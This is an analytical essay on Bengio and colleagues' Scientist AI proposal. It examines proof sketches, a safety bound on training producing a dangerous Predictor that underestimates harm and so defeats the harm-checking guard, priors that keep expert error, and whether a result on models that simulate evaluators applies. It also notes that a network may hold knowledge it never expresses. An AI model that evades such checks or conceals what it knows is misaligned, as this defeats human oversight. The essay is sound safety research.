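Bengio and colleagues use the labels "Theorem" and "Proposition" for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements, and "Claim" and "Assumption" for statements they support with informal arguments.

| Statement | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement 3.16, informative data | As the dataset grows, it reveals as much about the causal model as all observable variables together could | Demanded of the data |
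| Assumption 4.10, factual latent dominance | In the most probable causal models, properties of the world play a central part in explaining what people say | Argued |
| Assumption 4.11, adequate semantics | With enough data and computation, the Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement unless the data do | Argued |
| Assumption 4.13, convergence | On nearly all questions that users ask, the Predictor's probability approaches the posterior | Assumed |
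| Proposition 4.14, epistemic caution | Questions on which the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare | Proved from 4.13 |
| Claim 4.19, accuracy | The Predictor approaches the posterior, covers the intended meaning and is cautious | Argued, mainly from 4.11 and 4.13 |
| Theorem 5.26, safety | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | A bound proved from a limit on what training does; argued to be small |

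Epistemic caution has a short proof. Suppose a question counts as a failure when the Predictor gives it a probability above 95% and the posterior gives it one below 90%, or when the Predictor's is below 5% and the posterior's is above 10%. The two probabilities then differ by more than 5 percentage points on every failure, so if the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all questions, the share of failures must shrink to zero.

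Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor may remain overconfident on rare questions. The proposition also compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the facts, so a Predictor that assigns 99% probability to a widely held false belief counts as cautious if the posterior does the same.

The guarantee is stronger for statements that follow logically from the records. If the records are true, the posterior for such a statement is correct and equals either 0 or 1. Bengio said in the talk that a confident answer can then be trusted, although the system may not reveal everything it could deduce. In the worst case, it would confirm only the deductions that people would accept.

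Most questions about the world can't be settled by deduction. A user can instead ask whether the posterior probability of some harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. The answer is a mathematical fact once the prior and the data are fixed. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.01, an estimate between 0.91 and 0.94 means the answer is yes. The user then knows that the posterior lies in that range, but not whether it is a good guide to the world.

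### What the safety bound covers

In deployment, surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a designated harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that causes this check to fail by repeatedly underestimating the danger. At every step of training, this probability is at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

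Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could damage the mental health of 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

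Mistakes that come from imitating people are far from independent, because a Predictor that reported popular opinion would make the same mistake wherever people underestimate the same risk. Such Predictors may be rare before training, but training on human reports could make them much more common, and C would then be large. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. That removes one reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but training could still favour Predictors that imitate people, because imitation helps to explain what people write.

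The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If everyone wrongly believes that a chemical is harmless, and the posterior also assigns a low probability to harm, a Predictor that repeats the error doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't address whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect a real hazard. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

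### A posterior that stays at its prior

Consider the earlier model in which half the claims are true, people are right about a share q of them, and every record is a report that copies H. The probability of any set of reports is the same for every value of q. If the prior for q is independent of everything else, Bayes' rule gives

P(q | reports) = P(reports | q) · P(q) / P(reports) = P(q)

because P(reports | q) and P(reports) are equal. The posterior for q is therefore the prior.

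Suppose the prior gives equal weight to q = 0.8 and q = 0.95. After a million reports the weights are still equal. If the reports leave no doubt that people accept a claim, an ideal Predictor gives it a probability of 0.875, the average of the two values. If the prior had put all its weight on 0.95, the Predictor would give 0.95 even if people were right only 80% of the time, and further reports would not correct this.

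Requirement 4.6 doesn't change this calculation, because T was already one of the model's latent variables. Separate syntax lets a user ask whether a claim is true, rather than what people say about it, but it provides no information about how often the consensus is right.

The requirement of informative data doesn't help either, because it compares the dataset only with what is observable. If only reports can be observed, the observable variables contain no information about q, so a dataset with no information about q still fully meets the requirement.

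The prior could even concentrate the posterior on one model. Bengio and colleagues prefer a prior that gives exponentially more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. A model in which people are always right can leave out the mechanism for their errors. If that makes its description 20 bits shorter, the prior favours it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Reports that fit both models equally well don't change those odds.

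Real text records changes of mind, which rules out a model in which people are always right. Biologists gave different numbers of human chromosomes in 1950 and 1960, so at least one of those numbers was wrong. If opinion reversed between two dates on 10% of a set of claims whose truth doesn't change, the error rates at those dates must add up to at least 10%. These reversals give no information about errors that nobody has corrected.

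### What factual observations add

A factual observation of a claim reveals T directly. If the prior again puts equal weight on q = 0.8 and q = 0.95, and factual observations show that people were right about eight of ten claims, the weight on 0.8 rises from 50% to 80%, because this result is about four times as probable if q is 0.8 as if it is 0.95. The Predictor's answer for another claim that people accept then falls from 0.875 to 0.83. With 1,000 settled claims, an analyst could estimate q to within about 2.5 percentage points.

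This depends on correct labels, since the posterior treats every factual observation as certainly true. Painter's count of 48 came from looking at slides, so a curator in the 1930s might have entered it as a direct measurement. The posterior would then have given 48 a probability of 1, and no later reports could have lowered it. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may introduce rare errors. They recommend checking data quality and abstaining more often where safety is at stake.

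A stricter curator would have recorded only that Painter reported 48, which avoids the false certainty. But most measurements reach a dataset because somebody wrote them down, so applying this rule everywhere would leave few observations recorded as facts.

The remaining factual observations would also be unevenly spread across subjects. Proofs, computer programs and automatic instruments supply many, but Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable. Factual observations about chromosomes show how reliable people are about hidden intentions only if reliability on one subject is related to reliability on the other. If the prior treats q as independent for each subject, then q for a subject without factual observations stays at its prior, however many observations there are on other subjects. A prior that links the subjects would let those observations inform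 q for the unobserved subject, but the data couldn't show whether the link was correct.

### How one fact could explain many reports

Bengio and colleagues expect factual variables to dominate because a single fact can explain what many sources say in many contexts. A model that treats each report as a separate event needs a separate explanation for each.

This argument is strong when groups form their opinions independently. Suppose three scientific communities have no contact, and each is right about 80% of claims. Any two of them agree on 68% of claims, a correlation of 0.36. Each community's opinion is then a separate observation of T, and the formula for three observers gives 2q − 1 = 0.6, so q is 0.8, or 0.2 with true and false swapped. Reports alone can therefore reveal how often people are right if the reports don't all pass through one shared opinion. But communities may all rely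 on the same early studies, and the forty studies that confirmed Painter's number were hardly independent. If this shared reliance makes the communities agree on 96% of claims, the formula puts the accuracy of each at 98%, however often they are actually right.

The argument is weaker when the alternative to truth is a shared belief. Assumption 4.10 contrasts communication acts with all other properties of the world, which include what biologists believe. "Biologists believe that the number is 48" explains the textbooks, lectures and exam answers of 1950 as compactly as a fact about cells would. The assumption could therefore hold with H as the dominant variable. Similarly, small models in Krestnikov's experiments showed no preference for correct mathematics over an equally common and equally coherent false system.

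Bengio and colleagues also argue that shared wording anchors the meaning of a latent statement. The words "human cells have 48 chromosomes" appear in the factual statement, in reports by many authors, and in statements that imply or contradict it. Any other meaning the Predictor gave the factual statement would have to fit all these uses, and a strange meaning would make its model longer. This is a good reason to expect that "chromosomes" won't come to mean "ribosomes". It is a weaker reason to expect that "x is true" won't come to mean "experts accept x", because a single short rule makes that change for every statement, and consistent experts accept paraphrases and implications of what they already accept and reject what contradicts it. Factual observations that conflict with expert opinion can distinguish the two meanings, so the anchoring is weakest where such observations are missing.

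Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should be uncertain or abstain where the anchoring is weak. An ideal posterior can do this. In the earlier example with one measurement, two solutions that fitted the data equally well assigned probabilities of 17.4% and 82.6% to a disputed claim. If the prior weights the solutions equally, the Predictor averages the two probabilities and answers 50%. This doesn't settle the dispute, but it is much safer than confidently repeating the consensus.

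However, the uncertainty is only as good as the prior. If the prior odds were a million to one in favour of the consensus, the answer would be far from 50%. The assumption of adequate semantics also includes the claim that the actual network will preserve such uncertainty, which the propositions don't prove.

### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

According to Friedl and colleagues, their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and they name the Scientist AI, citing a description from 2025. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both their paper and the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.)

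The theorem that correct feedback may still produce an evaluation simulator does not apply directly to the Predictor. The theorem assumes that an evaluator scores each answer and that two goals tie in training. No evaluator scores the Predictor's answers, and the Predictor's ideal loss is zero only if it matches the posterior on every question. Two Predictors that give different probabilities for "human cells have 48 chromosomes" can't both have zero ideal loss, so there is no tie.

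But nobody can calculate this ideal loss, because the exact posterior would take far too much computation. In practice, training can check how well the Predictor explains the records and whether its probabilities are consistent. A Predictor that takes "x is true" to mean that experts believe x may do as well on those checks as one that takes it to mean that x is actually true. If so, the more general lemma behind the theorem applies, because it covers any training objective with such a tie. The Scientist AI relies on its prior to break the tie, so the prior has to favour truth and the training method has to implement the prior faithfully.

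Because the Predictor gives numerical probabilities, it is closer to the literature on proper scoring rules, which Friedl and colleagues distinguish from their own problem. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Applying the rule requires an observed outcome, such as whether it rained, so it can't be used for a latent claim that no record settles.

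Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partly mitigated. The Explainer has to put its reasons into sentences, and a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities and a higher loss. But the network could hold information that it never expresses in words. Epistemic caution allows this, since it restricts only the Predictor's confident outputs.

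### Tests, experiments and criticism

Bengio and colleagues propose to test the meaning of factual statements with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in only one respect. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" should get a probability near 1, while "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" should get a probability near 0. Paraphrases and translations should get equal probabilities, and contradictory statements should not both be probable. Other tests would use the factual form on subjects that the training data cover mostly through reports.

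The flat-Earth pair separates truth from the claims of a small group, but a variable for expert opinion would also separate them. A stricter pair would use an error that experts share, as in the earlier test with 1950s textbooks and microscope images. If adding the images as factual observations lowered the probability of "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", while the Predictor still gave a high probability to biologists saying 48, that would be evidence that the factual form tracks T.

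When someone asked Bengio after the talk which part might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables would drift. He suggested checking their meaning against how an ordinary language model understands the same words. That check could reveal a bizarre meaning but might miss a drift from truth to expert opinion.

The 2026 paper is theoretical. It sets out requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components (*LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*, 2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as being built. The Predictor is supposed to start from random weights, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized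 data could provide some evidence sooner.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a related idea, but it labels evaluators instead of documents, so it isn't a test of the Scientist AI. Still, three of its nine training runs on arithmetic failed, which suggests that a model may not use a label about reliability as intended.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a system can't work out what causes what from passive data, however much it has, without causal assumptions or the ability to act. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a simple case in which their framework can't tell whether a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds or the reverse. But the objection is too strong for data that include other people's experiments, because a record of a randomized trial contains the result of an intervention even if the system that reads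 it never intervenes.

A commenter on the essay replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as "humans are usually right about the causal language they use". This assumes that q in the earlier model is high. The assumption may well be reasonable, but reports of a shared opinion can't determine the value of q.

Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI averages over both and doesn't seek an experiment to decide between them. They intend this as a safety feature, because a system with the goal of settling such questions would have a reason to act on the world. In 1950, a Scientist AI would not have sought better chromosome preparations, so people would have had to make them on their own initiative.
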